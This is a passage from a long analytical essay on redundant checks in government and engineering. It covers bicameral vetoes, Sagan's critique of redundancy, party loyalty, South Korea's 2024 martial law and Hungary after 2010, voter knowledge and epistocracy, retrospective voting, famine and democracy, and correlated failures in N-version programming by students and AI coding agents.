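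The two systems give different results only when the two evaluators disagree, so only those cases determine which is better. With the chambers' figures, they disagree on a good proposal with a probability of 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and on a bad one with a probability of 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If a bad proposal does as much harm as a good one does good, requiring both approvals is better unless more than 64 per cent of proposals are good. If a bad proposal does ten times as much harm, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent. This is probably the best argument for vetoes over drastic and irreversible acts, such as abolishing elections, but it gives much less support to vetoes over ordinary budgets.

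The calculation assumes that evaluators behave the same way in either system. Sah and Stiglitz show that they would not, since an evaluator who knows that someone else will recheck the decision has good reason to be less strict. This can be sensible, because it saves good projects that two strict evaluators would reject, but it also lets more bad ones through. If each chamber relaxes until it passes 45 per cent of bad measures, about 20 per cent survive both, as many as would survive one careful chamber. Such adjustments can reverse the ranking of the two systems. In one of Sah and Stiglitz's examples, where evaluators choose their own standards, the polyarchy does better when most proposals are bad, because its evaluators become strict and a second chance then saves good projects with little risk of approving bad ones.

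### Spare parts that know about each other

Madison's design also contains redundancy. It divides power first between the federal and state governments and then among the branches of each, which he called a "double security". Landau argued for duplicated offices with the story of a pilot whose rudder malfunctioned and who landed safely using other features of the aircraft. Duplication therefore helps an organisation cope with trouble that nobody planned for. It also exposes errors, as it did with the Defense Department's satellite launches. A government with only one intelligence agency would have no rival estimate to compare with its own.

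The rush to put more guards at American nuclear sites after September 2001 prompted Scott Sagan's reply. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) argued that adding guards could make the sites less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces the three parts of his argument.

Backups can interact in hidden ways that make a system less safe. Sagan imagines an aircraft on which 40 per cent of engine failures, such as fires and explosions, destroy the other engines as well. If each engine fails on 1 per cent of flights, the aircraft is lost on 1 per cent of flights with one engine, 0.80 per cent with two, and 1.20 per cent with three. The third engine adds almost no protection as a spare, but it adds another source of destructive failures. Similarly, each extra guard is another person terrorists might recruit, and each extra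 official with a veto is another person someone might bribe.

Another part is the social shirking that Downer also reported. Legislators can shirk too, for instance by passing a bill they believe is unconstitutional and leaving it to the courts. Law & Liberty's *Too Many Steps of Review?* describes similar free riding among academic reviewers and suggests that it can occur wherever a system has several veto points.

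Sagan's remaining worry is that people who trust their backups take bigger risks. Two rubber O-rings sealed a critical joint in the space shuttle Challenger's booster rocket. The night before the January 1986 launch, four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds when an official reminded them of the second ring, but the cold stiffened both rings. In explaining the decision, the official commission instead emphasised pressure to launch on time, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan blamed a culture that had gradually come to accept the risk.

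How much shirking matters depends on assumptions that nobody has measured. In one of Sagan's models, a lone guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, instead had each added guard lower the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level. The force then peaks at about 92 per cent with five guards and never collapses. If the reduction is only 5 per cent, the force soon reaches nearly 100 per cent. Bunn also suggested that extra guards could make each one more effective, since people who expect to lose a fight tend to run away. He recommended collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, found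 support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses, but in a computer simulation, which can only show what follows from its assumptions.

The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule applies a similar argument to constitutions in *The Constitution of Risk* (2014). He argues that designers who concentrate on preventing abuse tend to forget that their precautions carry risks too. A government too weak to oppress anyone may also be too weak to stop private violence or an invasion. Precautions may also provoke the abuse they were meant to prevent, if they cause deadlock that leaves the public frustrated enough to support a leader who promises to break it. Vermeule wants designers to weigh all these risks together. *Redundancy* (Bednar, 2012) makes a related point about federations, whose safeguards can fail by punishing too often as well as too rarely.

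Madison doubted that the president should have an absolute veto, because a president might be too timid to use it on ordinary occasions and might treacherously abuse it on extraordinary ones. Montesquieu thought the tribunes of ancient Rome did great harm because they could block executive action as well as legislation.

### Party loyalty across the branches

Madison expected officeholders to defend their own branch. In their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers", the law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued that officeholders mostly defend their party. According to The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves*, they thought it fantasy to expect a Congress to check a president of its own party out of institutional pride, and one party has controlled both Congress and the presidency most of the time since 1832. In the example of the two chambers, party loyalty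 pushes the error correlation towards 1, so the second approval adds little.

Levinson and Pildes argue that courts do not fill the gap when the president's party controls Congress. Judges usually uphold what a president does if Congress has authorised it or kept quiet, and a Congress of the president's party tends to authorise it or keep quiet. Strong judicial review may therefore be possible "only when least necessary". Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party some of the majority's investigative tools, which would restore opposing motives without waiting for an election.

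American history mostly fits their argument. New America's *There is no separation of powers without divided government* lists Watergate, the Church Committee's 1975 inquiry into domestic spying and the Iran-Contra hearings, all of which took place under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress. The House has impeached presidents four times, including Donald Trump twice, and each time the president's opponents controlled it. But these are famous cases, and quieter resistance within a president's own party would leave less evidence. Cass Sunstein thought the thesis might be overstated in places, and mentioned Arlen Specter, a Republican committee chairman who tried, without much success, to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president.

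Divided government is not always enough to check a president either. Gregory Elinson, a legal scholar, argues that disagreements within parties also help determine whether Congress resists presidents. According to Balkinization's *Party Divisions and Separation of Powers* (2020), disagreements among House Democrats delayed the first impeachment inquiry into Trump for many months and narrowed the charges. But a split in the president's own party can help Congress resist by supplying votes the opposition lacks.

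### The conditions for a working check

A check can break down at several points. The people doing the checking must owe their positions to someone other than the people they check, and must have their own reasons to resist them. They need information from independent sources and the legal power to act before it is too late. Soldiers, police and civil servants must then be willing to obey them rather than whoever is breaking the rules.

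Separate offices do not guarantee that powers will check each other. Montesquieu's example was Venice, which assigned the legislative, executive and judicial powers to three different bodies. All their members belonged to the same nobility, so he judged that the three bodies formed "almost one and the same power".

#### South Korea after December 2024

On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in South Korea, and the military banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's. He justified this partly by complaining about the opposition's budget cuts and its repeated impeachments of officials, a reaction of the kind that worries Vermeule and Bednar. Soldiers entered the Assembly building while members climbed its fences and their staff barricaded the doors. Within about three hours, 190 of the 300 members had gathered and voted unanimously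 to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to comply with such a vote, and Yoon did so before dawn. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection.

Most of the conditions held. Voters had elected the Assembly separately from the president and had given 192 seats to opposition parties, which had an obvious motive to resist. Members could see the soldiers, so they didn't need an official report to know what was happening. Levinson and Pildes's argument explains the vote against martial law, which required 151 votes, fewer than the opposition alone had. But impeachment required 200, so at least eight had to come from Yoon's own party. The first attempt failed when nearly all of that party's members stayed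 away. The second, a week later, got 204 votes because the party had split.

Obedience was the most uncertain condition. Commanders testified that Yoon had ordered them to drag members out of the chamber, and the Constitutional Court accepted their testimony. The court said that the Assembly was able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. The Assembly's protection therefore depended partly on people whom no constitution lists as a check. The court itself was weakened for a time because three of its nine seats were empty, removal required six votes, and the acting president refused to appoint the judges whom the Assembly had chosen. His successor appointed two of them.

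#### Hungary after 2010

Yoon's attempt was sudden and visible, but Hungary's government dismantled the checks on itself gradually and mostly by legal means. In 2010 Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, and its ally won 53 per cent of the vote and 68 per cent of the seats in the single-chamber parliament, more than the two thirds needed to amend the constitution.

The new majority changed how parliament nominated constitutional judges, so that it no longer needed the opposition's agreement. It took away most of the Constitutional Court's power to review budget and tax laws, and increased the court's size from 11 judges to 15. In 2011 it adopted a new constitution without opposition votes. It also cut the retirement age of ordinary judges from 70 to 62, which forced many senior judges out at once. The European Union's Court of Justice ruled in 2012 that the lower retirement age was unlawful age discrimination,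 but by then the government had filled many of the vacancies.

Hungary still had a parliament, a president and a Constitutional Court that could strike down laws, and officials generally obeyed the courts. But these bodies were no longer selected separately, and so they lost their opposed motives. This is close to Montesquieu's description of Venice. A formally independent body can be a very weak check when the people it checks have chosen its members. Madison's hope that judges with secure tenure would forget who appointed them seems too optimistic when one party fills a whole court within a few years.

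Hungary still held elections, although Fidesz had redrawn the districts and its allies owned much of the press. In April 2026 voters ended Fidesz's sixteen years in power and gave Péter Magyar's Tisza party more than two thirds of the seats. That majority lets the new government repair the courts without Fidesz's consent. It also means that parliament checks Magyar as little as it checked Orbán in 2010, though he still faces officials whom Fidesz appointed for long terms.

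### Many countries, and the voters in them

Two cases are too few to tell how often checks hold. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which asks country experts to rate political institutions, reported in 2025 that 45 countries were becoming more autocratic and 19 more democratic. It counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies outnumbered democracies. Nearly all of these countries, including the autocracies, have courts and legislatures.

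Recoveries are also common. *When Autocratization Is Reversed* (Marina Nord and colleagues, 2025) found that 52 per cent of the declines in democracy since 1900 later turned around, and 73 per cent of those in the last thirty years. Neither figure isolates the effect of separated powers. A country may recover because a court resisted, voters changed the government or a dictator lost a war.

If the branches fail to check each other, Madison's primary control, the voters, remains. Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested that control in *Democracy in America?* (2020) by asking Americans to choose between pairs of invented candidates whose parties and policies varied at random. Some candidates also took an undemocratic position, such as ignoring rulings by judges whom the other party had appointed, or closing polling stations in areas that supported the other party. Candidates who took such a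 position lost about 11.7 per cent of their vote share. When Graham and Svolik looked only at combinations of party and policy that resemble real elections, the loss fell to 3.5 per cent. A loss of that size could still decide a close race, but a politician in a safe district could ignore it.

*In Europe, Democracy Erodes from the Right* (Svolik and colleagues, 2023) reports similar experiments in seven European countries. Voters punished undemocratic candidates, but supporters of the illiberal right were noticeably more forgiving. The candidates were invented and the choices had no consequences for participants, so voters may behave differently in real elections, in either direction.

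Graham and Svolik interpret their results as a trade-off, in which voters recognise a violation but care more about taxes or abortion. Suthan Krishnarajan's *Rationalizing Democracy* (2023) offers another explanation, based on his finding that people tend to see an undemocratic act as democratic when it serves policies they support. Such voters value democracy and sincerely believe they are defending it, so they would need to accept that closing polling stations was wrong, as well as learn that a politician had done it.

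## Voter studies: whether elections correct errors or collect them

Voters can protect a country by choosing a good government or by removing a bad one. Removing a bad one is easier, since people can notice that life has become worse without understanding why.

### The case for trusting electorates

Fairness alone does not explain why people hold elections. Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, points out that tossing a coin between the candidates would be just as fair and much cheaper. Citizens would all have equal influence because none of them would have any. Hardly anyone would accept laws made this way, so Estlund infers that people want elections partly because they expect voters to make better choices than a coin toss would.

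Estlund's theory, epistemic proceduralism, requires democratic decisions to be only modestly better than chance. A democratic law has authority, even if the law itself is not good, because the procedure behind it tends to produce good decisions, and does so better than any other procedure acceptable from every reasonable point of view. Estlund compares this to a jury trial, where a jailer who disagrees with a guilty verdict should still not release the prisoner, and neighbours should not punish a man whom a jury has acquitted. Verdicts would not have this force if juries reached them at random. Estlund accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this gives them a right to rule: "You might be correct. But what makes you boss?" He doesn't think Condorcet's jury theorem fits real electorates, and relies instead on public discussion to make their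 decisions better than chance.

Other philosophers are more optimistic about voters. In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Hélène Landemore argues that including everyone is the best way to get the variety of viewpoints that helps a group solve problems. *Epistemic Democracy and Sortition* (2014), a blog post about her book, adds the condition that voters have no "systemic bias". Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann rely more on the number of voters in *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (2018), which builds on Condorcet's theorem. A bias that most voters share would undermine both arguments.

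Some supporters of democracy prefer not to defend elections by their results. The political theorist Nadia Urbinati, who debated Landemore in *Roundtable on Epistemic Democracy and its Critics* (Knight, Landemore and Urbinati, 2016), values democracy for the equal freedom it gives citizens, including the freedom to make mistakes and change their minds.

### The miracle of aggregation

Many voters know very little about politics, but their ignorance may not matter if their errors cancel out. Political scientists call this the miracle of aggregation. Suppose that 10,000 people vote between Smith and Jones, and Smith is the better candidate. One thousand voters know this and choose Smith. The other 9,000 know nothing and choose at random, so about 4,500 vote each way and Smith wins by roughly 5,500 votes to 4,500. Chance will seldom shift Smith's total by more than about 100 votes, and Smith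 would still win if nearly 500 votes went to Jones instead. The electorate therefore chooses the same candidate as it would if every voter were informed.

Now suppose that the uninformed voters lean towards Jones, perhaps because his name comes first on the ballot. If 60 per cent of them choose him, Smith gets 1,000 + 3,600 = 4,600 votes and loses. Jones overtakes Smith once his share of the uninformed vote passes 55.6 per cent. If only 2 per cent of the electorate is informed, he needs just over 51 per cent. A larger electorate with the same mix of voters doesn't help, because the biased votes increase in proportion.

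In "Uninformed Votes" (1996), the political scientist Larry Bartels used surveys from six American presidential elections to test whether uninformed voters' errors cancel out. He estimated how each person would have voted if they had known as much as the best-informed people of similar age, income, religion and other characteristics. On average, this knowledge would have changed a person's probability of voting for a given candidate by about ten percentage points. Many of these changes cancelled out across the electorate, but incumbent presidents still did almost five points better, and Democrats almost two points better, than they would have with fully informed voters. Either difference could decide a close election. However, Bartels assumed that uninformed people would draw the same conclusions as similar people who had chosen to follow politics.

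### Why voters stay uninformed

In *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), the economist Anthony Downs explained why a sensible person might not bother to learn about politics, a choice known as rational ignorance. Suppose electing the better candidate is worth $1,000 to a voter, and her chance of casting the deciding vote is one in ten million. Her vote then gains her a hundredth of a cent on average, so she has little reason to spend an evening reading about tax policy.

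The calculation assumes that she is selfish. If 300 million other people would each gain $1,000 as well, and she cares about them as much as herself, the expected benefit of her vote is about $30,000. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan made a similar argument in 2007 to explain why people vote at all. So how much a rational voter would learn depends partly on what she values.

The economist Bryan Caplan describes voters who are confidently wrong, whereas Downs's voter lacks information. In *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007), he argues that people enjoy some beliefs and keep them when being wrong does them no harm, which he calls rational irrationality. A shopkeeper who refuses to stock foreign goods because he dislikes foreigners loses money and may reconsider. If he votes for a tariff out of the same dislike, his one vote almost certainly won't change the result, so he has no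 reason to reconsider.

Caplan's evidence came from a 1996 survey in which 1,510 members of the American public and 250 economists answered the same questions. The public was much more likely than the economists to blame the country's economic troubles on foreign aid, immigration and companies sending jobs abroad. Most of the difference remained after Caplan adjusted for income, job security and ideology, so he concluded that economists were not simply defending their own interests. If he is right, voters' errors mostly point in one direction and the miracle of aggregation fails. But the survey measures disagreement with economists, who can also be wrong together, as they were about the recession that began in late 2007. Some of its questions, such as whether companies pay their top executives too much, concern values as well as facts.

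The legal scholar Ilya Somin combines these arguments with decades of surveys of political knowledge. In 2014, for example, the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that only 36 per cent of American adults could name all three branches of their government. In *Democracy and Political Ignorance* (2013), Somin proposes a smaller, more decentralised state as a remedy. People choosing where to live know their choice will take effect, so they have more reason to study the alternatives than they do before an election.

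### Weighting votes by knowledge

In *Against Democracy*, the Georgetown philosopher Jason Brennan argues that nobody has a fundamental right to a share of political power, and that taking part in politics tends to make people more biased and meaner. He recommends experimenting with epistocracy, the rule of the knowledgeable. A government might require voters to pass a test, give extra votes to people who do well on one, or let a council of qualified citizens veto laws. In another version, everyone votes and takes a short quiz, and statisticians then estimate, much as Bartels did, what the public would have chosen if it had been fully informed.

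Several replies to Brennan question whether voters need to know so much. In 1988 Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance, which few people could have explained. Arthur Lupia, a political scientist, found that voters who knew little about the proposals but knew which ones the insurance industry supported voted much like well-informed people. Party labels can help in the same way. These shortcuts work as long as the source is a reliable guide to the voter's interests, but if it is misleading, everyone who relies on it makes the same error.

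A quiz may also be a poor test of competence. Estlund notes that parents do badly in surveys about raising children, yet many raise them well. In an experiment that Markus Prior and Lupia published in 2008, people answered more political questions correctly when they got a dollar for each right answer or had a day to find the answers. A low score can therefore reflect a lack of interest in the quiz. Even a perfect quiz would test only knowledge, so a cruel or selfish voter could get every question right.

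Brennan's critics also doubt that better-educated voters would agree on good policies. A review published by Brookings points out that professors disagree about politics and can be highly partisan. Somin shares Brennan's low opinion of voters, but concludes in *The promise and peril of epistocracy* (2019) that nobody knows enough to make epistocracy work well. Someone would have to write the test, and the governing party would want to influence the questions. Dimitri Landa and Ryan Pevnick argued in 2020 that representative democracy already gives most of the power to people voters chose for their ability, while leaving every citizen an equal vote. They also published a review of political meritocracy in 2025.

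A knowledge test could also hurt the people it excludes, however well the remaining voters understood economics. The economist Thomas Fujiwara studied nearly the reverse of Brennan's experiment. Brazilians used to write a candidate's name or number on a paper ballot, and many with little education spoiled their votes by accident. When Brazil introduced voting machines in the late 1990s, far more of these votes counted. Fujiwara found that state governments then shifted spending towards health care. Less educated mothers made more prenatal visits and had fewer underweight babies, while other mothers saw no such change. A knowledge test would probably exclude many of the same people whose votes the machines helped to count.

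### Blaming governments for bad luck

In retrospective voting, people judge a government by how things have gone since it took office. Law & Liberty's *What Democracy Is, and Isn't* describes this as one of the main reasons many political scientists think ill-informed voters can still control politicians. Voters don't need to understand monetary policy to dismiss a government that has let prices soar. But they need to distinguish a government's performance from its luck. Otherwise they may dismiss a good leader or keep a bad one.

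Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued that voters often fail to make this distinction. In July 1916 sharks killed four people in New Jersey, and frightened tourists stayed away from the coast. When President Woodrow Wilson ran for re-election that November, his vote in the four main beach counties was about three percentage points lower than Achen and Bartels predicted from his 1912 results and the pattern in the rest of the state. They called this "blind retrospection" because Wilson couldn't control sharks.

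Fowler and Hall (2016), in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, collected all 97 recorded fatal shark attacks in the United States from 1872 to 2012. They estimated that an attack lowered the vote for the president's party in that county by half a percentage point on average, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also compared coastal with inland counties in almost 600 state elections without shark attacks. Using Achen and Bartels's method, they found a statistically significant "effect" in 27 per cent of these elections, when chance alone should have produced one in about 5 per cent. Coastal voters often swing differently from inland voters for reasons unrelated to sharks.

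Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that they had never expected an ordinary shark attack to affect an election. In 1916, three quarters of the rooms at the shore resorts stood empty in high season, and people explicitly blamed Wilson. Achen and Bartels also defended leaving Essex County out of their calculations. Its Democratic boss had worked against Wilson in 1912, so that year's vote was a poor baseline. Including Essex makes the estimated effect slightly larger but less precise. They objected to the comparisons without shark attacks on the grounds that Fowler and Hall had not identified anything else that could have shifted the vote in the beach counties in 1916.

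Achen and Bartels are right that a study of 97 mostly obscure shark attacks cannot refute a claim about costly, highly publicised ones. But Fowler and Hall can show that vote swings as large as New Jersey's are common without naming another cause for that swing. The New Jersey case is therefore weak evidence, and Achen and Bartels's argument depends more on droughts, floods and other events that affect many elections.

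That evidence is also in dispute. A 2010 study found that incumbents do better when the local college football team wins shortly before an election. Fowler and Montagnes found no such effect for professional football, and the college result weakened when researchers added later games. *Irrelevant Events like College Football Games Do Not Likely Influence Elections* suggests that the published findings on tornadoes, droughts and floods are probably false positives or overestimates too. In *How Should We Think about Replicating Observational Studies?* (2023), Matthew Graham and colleagues, including two of the original football researchers, accept that the evidence is weaker than it first seemed but think that Fowler and Montagnes overstate their case.

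Voters may have a good reason to react to a disaster, since it tests how well officials prepare and respond. *Make It Rain?* (Gasper and Reeves, 2011) found that American voters punish presidents and governors for severe weather damage, but respond much more strongly to what those officials do. If a governor asks for federal help and the president refuses, the president loses votes and the governor gains them. *Natural Disasters and Electoral Consequences* (Choi, Noy and Sedai, 2025) similarly found that severe disasters between 1996 and 2020 reduced the vote for the president's party, and that federal disaster declarations won back many of the lost votes. But the effect depended heavily on whether the area already supported the president's party, so voters were not simply judging the response.

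The 2024 elections show how one cause can affect voters in many countries at once. According to VOA, every governing party that faced a national election in a developed country that year lost vote share. *Global Elections in 2024* (Wike, Fagan and Clancy, 2024) includes rising prices among voters' grievances, and the political scientist Rob Ford told Fortune (2024) that inflation was a major driver. The pandemic and the war in Ukraine had raised prices almost everywhere, so many voters probably blamed their own government for a problem it had only partly caused.

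The Freeman Spogli Institute's *Research Explores How Voter Capacity Shapes Democratic Outcomes* reports that incumbents also lose more often in poorer countries. There is little sign that worse politicians are the reason. Incumbents there may simply have less money to deliver what they promised.

### Whether elections remove poor performers

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan's *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* compared municipalities whose audits came out before the 2004 elections with equally corrupt ones whose audits came out after. According to J-PAL's *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*, each additional violation reported before the election reduced a mayor's chance of re-election by seven percentage points. Where voters had not yet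 seen an audit, corrupt mayors won as often as honest ones. Voters evidently disliked corruption and needed only the information to vote against it.

The prospect of re-election also seems to restrain mayors. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that mayors who could run again misappropriated 27 per cent less than those who could not. This looks like constraint rather than value correction, since the improvement depends on the mayor being eligible for re-election.

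But giving voters information often has no effect. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019), in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, combined six experiments in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso, Mexico and Uganda. Shortly before an election, researchers used leaflets, text messages or videos to give randomly chosen voters accurate information about their politicians' performance. Voters had plenty to learn, since the correlation between their existing beliefs and measured performance was only 0.053. Yet good news changed support for incumbents by 0.6 percentage points and bad news by 0.4, neither distinguishable from zero. The experiments could have missed effects smaller than about five points. Private leaflets may also work less well than Brazil's audits, which people heard about on local radio and could discuss with their neighbours. VoxDev's *How do voters respond to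 information on local politicians' performance?* (2024) describes a more successful case in Chile, where voters who learned of poor school results punished their mayors.

*Electoral Turnovers* (Marx, Pons and Rollet, 2024), the largest study, examines what happens to a country after voters remove its government. It covers 3,985 national elections held between 1946 and 2018, but mainly analyses the 2,488 with an identifiable incumbent. Governments tend to lose after a bad year, and economies often recover whoever is in power, so a simple comparison would give new governments too much credit. The study therefore concentrates on close elections, since countries that narrowly re-elected a government should resemble countries that narrowly rejected one. Over a typical four-year term, the countries that changed government did 0.28 standard deviations better on an index of economic performance,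 human development and democratic quality. Trade and inflation improved more than growth, and perceived corruption fell.

Chance largely decides nearly tied elections, so this finding measures the benefit of replacing a government and does not show that voters can identify bad ones. Marx and colleagues also found that the benefit largely held when unfavourable oil prices had hurt the incumbent. Punishing a government for bad luck may be unfair to its leaders without harming the country, because newcomers have more to prove and governments seem to deteriorate after years in power. Results for unemployment were less encouraging in an earlier study of established democracies, which its author summarised in Democratic Audit's *Economic performance does not necessarily improve when under-performing governments are ejected* (2014).

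In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) model how replacing politicians could work over the long run. Good politicians always make an effort, while opportunists may shirk. Voters see how an incumbent performs and decide whether to keep him. Good government is always possible in the long run. In some conditions, the fear of dismissal can keep opportunists working, although they may also settle into shirking. In other conditions, it never fully disciplines them, and good results depend on selecting politicians who would have worked hard anyway, which improves the values of the people in office without changing anyone's values.

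Voters contribute unevenly to this selection. *The Primary Path for Turning Legislative Effectiveness into Electoral Success* (Treul, Thomsen and colleagues, 2022) found that members of Congress who are effective lawmakers do better in primaries. Effective state legislators are also more likely to reach Congress, but because they are more likely to run. Among the state legislators who do run, voters are no more likely to choose the effective ones.

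### Famine and democracy

The best-known claim for elections as a safeguard is the economist Amartya Sen's, that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent democracy with a fairly free press. Rulers rarely go hungry, but voters can remove them for letting others starve, and newspaper reports give them time to act. During the famine of 1958 to 1961, China's government faced neither contested elections nor a free press, and local officials reported harvests that did not exist. Tens of millions of people died. Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess found some support for Sen's explanation in India, where state governments responded more strongly to crop failures and floods if more people read newspapers.

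Critics of Sen's claim that substantial famines don't happen in functioning democracies point to Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, where people starved under elected governments. Niger's president denied that there was a famine. Sen's defenders can answer that these were young democracies with weak newspapers, or that too few people died for the deaths to count as a substantial famine, but each answer makes the claim harder to test. Recent history still mostly fits the claim. For example, the famine that international monitors confirmed in Sudan in 2024 occurred during a war between two military leaders.

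Sen also recognised that self-interested voting could not explain the pattern. A famine usually threatens less than a tenth of the population, so its victims would lose any vote against everyone else. They need other voters to care about them, and Sen thought public discussion helped make those voters care. Britain was a democracy during the Bengal famine of 1943, but the people starving in Bengal could not vote in its elections.

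Visible emergencies attract this sympathy more easily than chronic poverty. Sen and Jean Drèze calculated that India's higher ordinary death rate caused more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had in total. Indian voters never punished a government for those deaths as they might have punished it for a famine.

### When the majority wants an injustice

Most of this research assumes that voters want something reasonable but may be wrong about how to get it. Better information can then help, as it did in Brazil. It helps much less when voters understand a policy and support it because of prejudice. In 1963 California's legislature banned racial discrimination in much of the housing market. The next year about 65 per cent of voters approved Proposition 14, which let owners refuse to sell or rent to anyone they chose. Many of these voters probably knew exactly what it would do,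 and the result may have accurately reflected what the majority wanted. California's supreme court struck the proposition down in 1966, and the US Supreme Court upheld that ruling in 1967.

Under Estlund's theory, such a vote can be a mistake, because he holds that some things are unjust whatever people think of them. He also says that a law can be too unjust to have authority. But adding voters does not protect against a prejudice that most of them share, just as enlarging a prejudiced court does not.

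Even what the majority wants can depend on the counting rule. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (Flanigan and Volić, 2026) gives an example in which eleven voters rank four candidates, and three respectable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots. Such disagreement seems rare in practice. In a database of about 3,000 real elections, two of those rules agreed more than 99 per cent of the time.

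The choice of rule has more effect on whether a minority gets any representatives at all. If 34 per cent of voters belong to a minority spread evenly across five single-member districts, the majority can win all five seats. Under the single transferable vote, in which voters rank the candidates for several seats at once, a candidate for one of five seats needs just over a sixth of the votes, so the same minority can win two seats if it votes together. Flanigan and Volić report that this system represents racial and ethnic minorities far more proportionally than single-member districts do. The difference matters more since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais*, which sharply limited the use of the Voting Rights Act to protect minority representation. Two members out of five can publicise an injustice and bargain over it, but they need a veto or a court to block it.

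## Controlled experiments on committees and redundant software

Researchers can test whether people working separately make the same mistakes by having many people write the same program alone, then giving every version the same problems. They can't do this with an election, because nobody can rerun one with the voters deciding separately.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

N-version programming applies von Neumann's voting machines to software. Several teams write a program from the same specification without talking to each other, a computer runs all the versions at once, and the system accepts the answer most of them give. By the 1980s, a two-version form controlled the wing flaps of an Airbus airliner. The method is worth its cost only if separately written programs seldom fail on the same input.

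Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared every answer with that of a trusted reference program.

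The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the average one failed on about 700 of the million tests. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests, but they did so on 1,255. Three or more would have failed together on less than one test, but they did so on 704. On two tests, eight of the 27 failed.

The shared faults turned up at both universities, so separating the programmers geographically didn't prevent them. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a line. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had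 revised after problems in an earlier experiment. Inexperience didn't fully explain the faults either, because the program by the most experienced real-time programmer contained several of them.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how people who never communicate can fail together. Let θ be the share of programmers whose version would fail on a particular input. The chance that a randomly chosen version fails is the average of θ over all inputs. The chance that two such versions both fail is the average of θ², which works out as

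(average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. The second is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 99 inputs in 100 are so easy that nobody fails, and half of all programmers fail on the remaining one. A single version then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together 0.0025 per cent of the time, but they do so 0.25 per cent of the time, a hundred times as often. Dietrich and Spiekermann's difficult problems limit juries in the same way.

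Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that work by different methods. Each method has its own θ, and the covariance between the two θs replaces the variance of θ. This covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard under one method are easy under the other, so deliberate variety could in principle make joint failures rarer than they would be if the programs failed independently.

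### Whether voting still pays

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students objected that Knight and Leveson had tested a casual classroom process. They argued that proper development methods would have removed most of the faults before the test. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990) that their programs were more reliable than those in the critics' published experiments for which failure rates had been reported. A NASA project with 20 programs from four universities, which used methods close to the ones Avizienis recommended, had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently.

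According to the reply, voting among three of the 27 programs cut the average failure rate from about 700 per million to 40, a reduction of about 94 per cent. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been roughly one per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate about fortyfold. In the NASA project, voting cut the rate from 6,000 per million to 200. Knight and Leveson never said that voting was useless, and the disagreement was largely about how much confidence it justifies.

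Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming that redundant programs fail independently when the required failure rate is extremely low, as it is for the most dangerous systems. A system allowed only one failure per billion hours would have to run for about 114,000 years before one failure was expected.

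*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI systems in place of students. The experiment used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 programs passed the entrance test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of the million tests, against 115 expected. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same tests. Many made the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

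Having programs vote in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But one program failed 10,469 times, which is more than half of the total for all the individual programs. Without it, the average for one program is about 173, so voting mainly protected against an unlucky choice of program. Voting did little about the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed 419 times.

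### Seeing other people's answers

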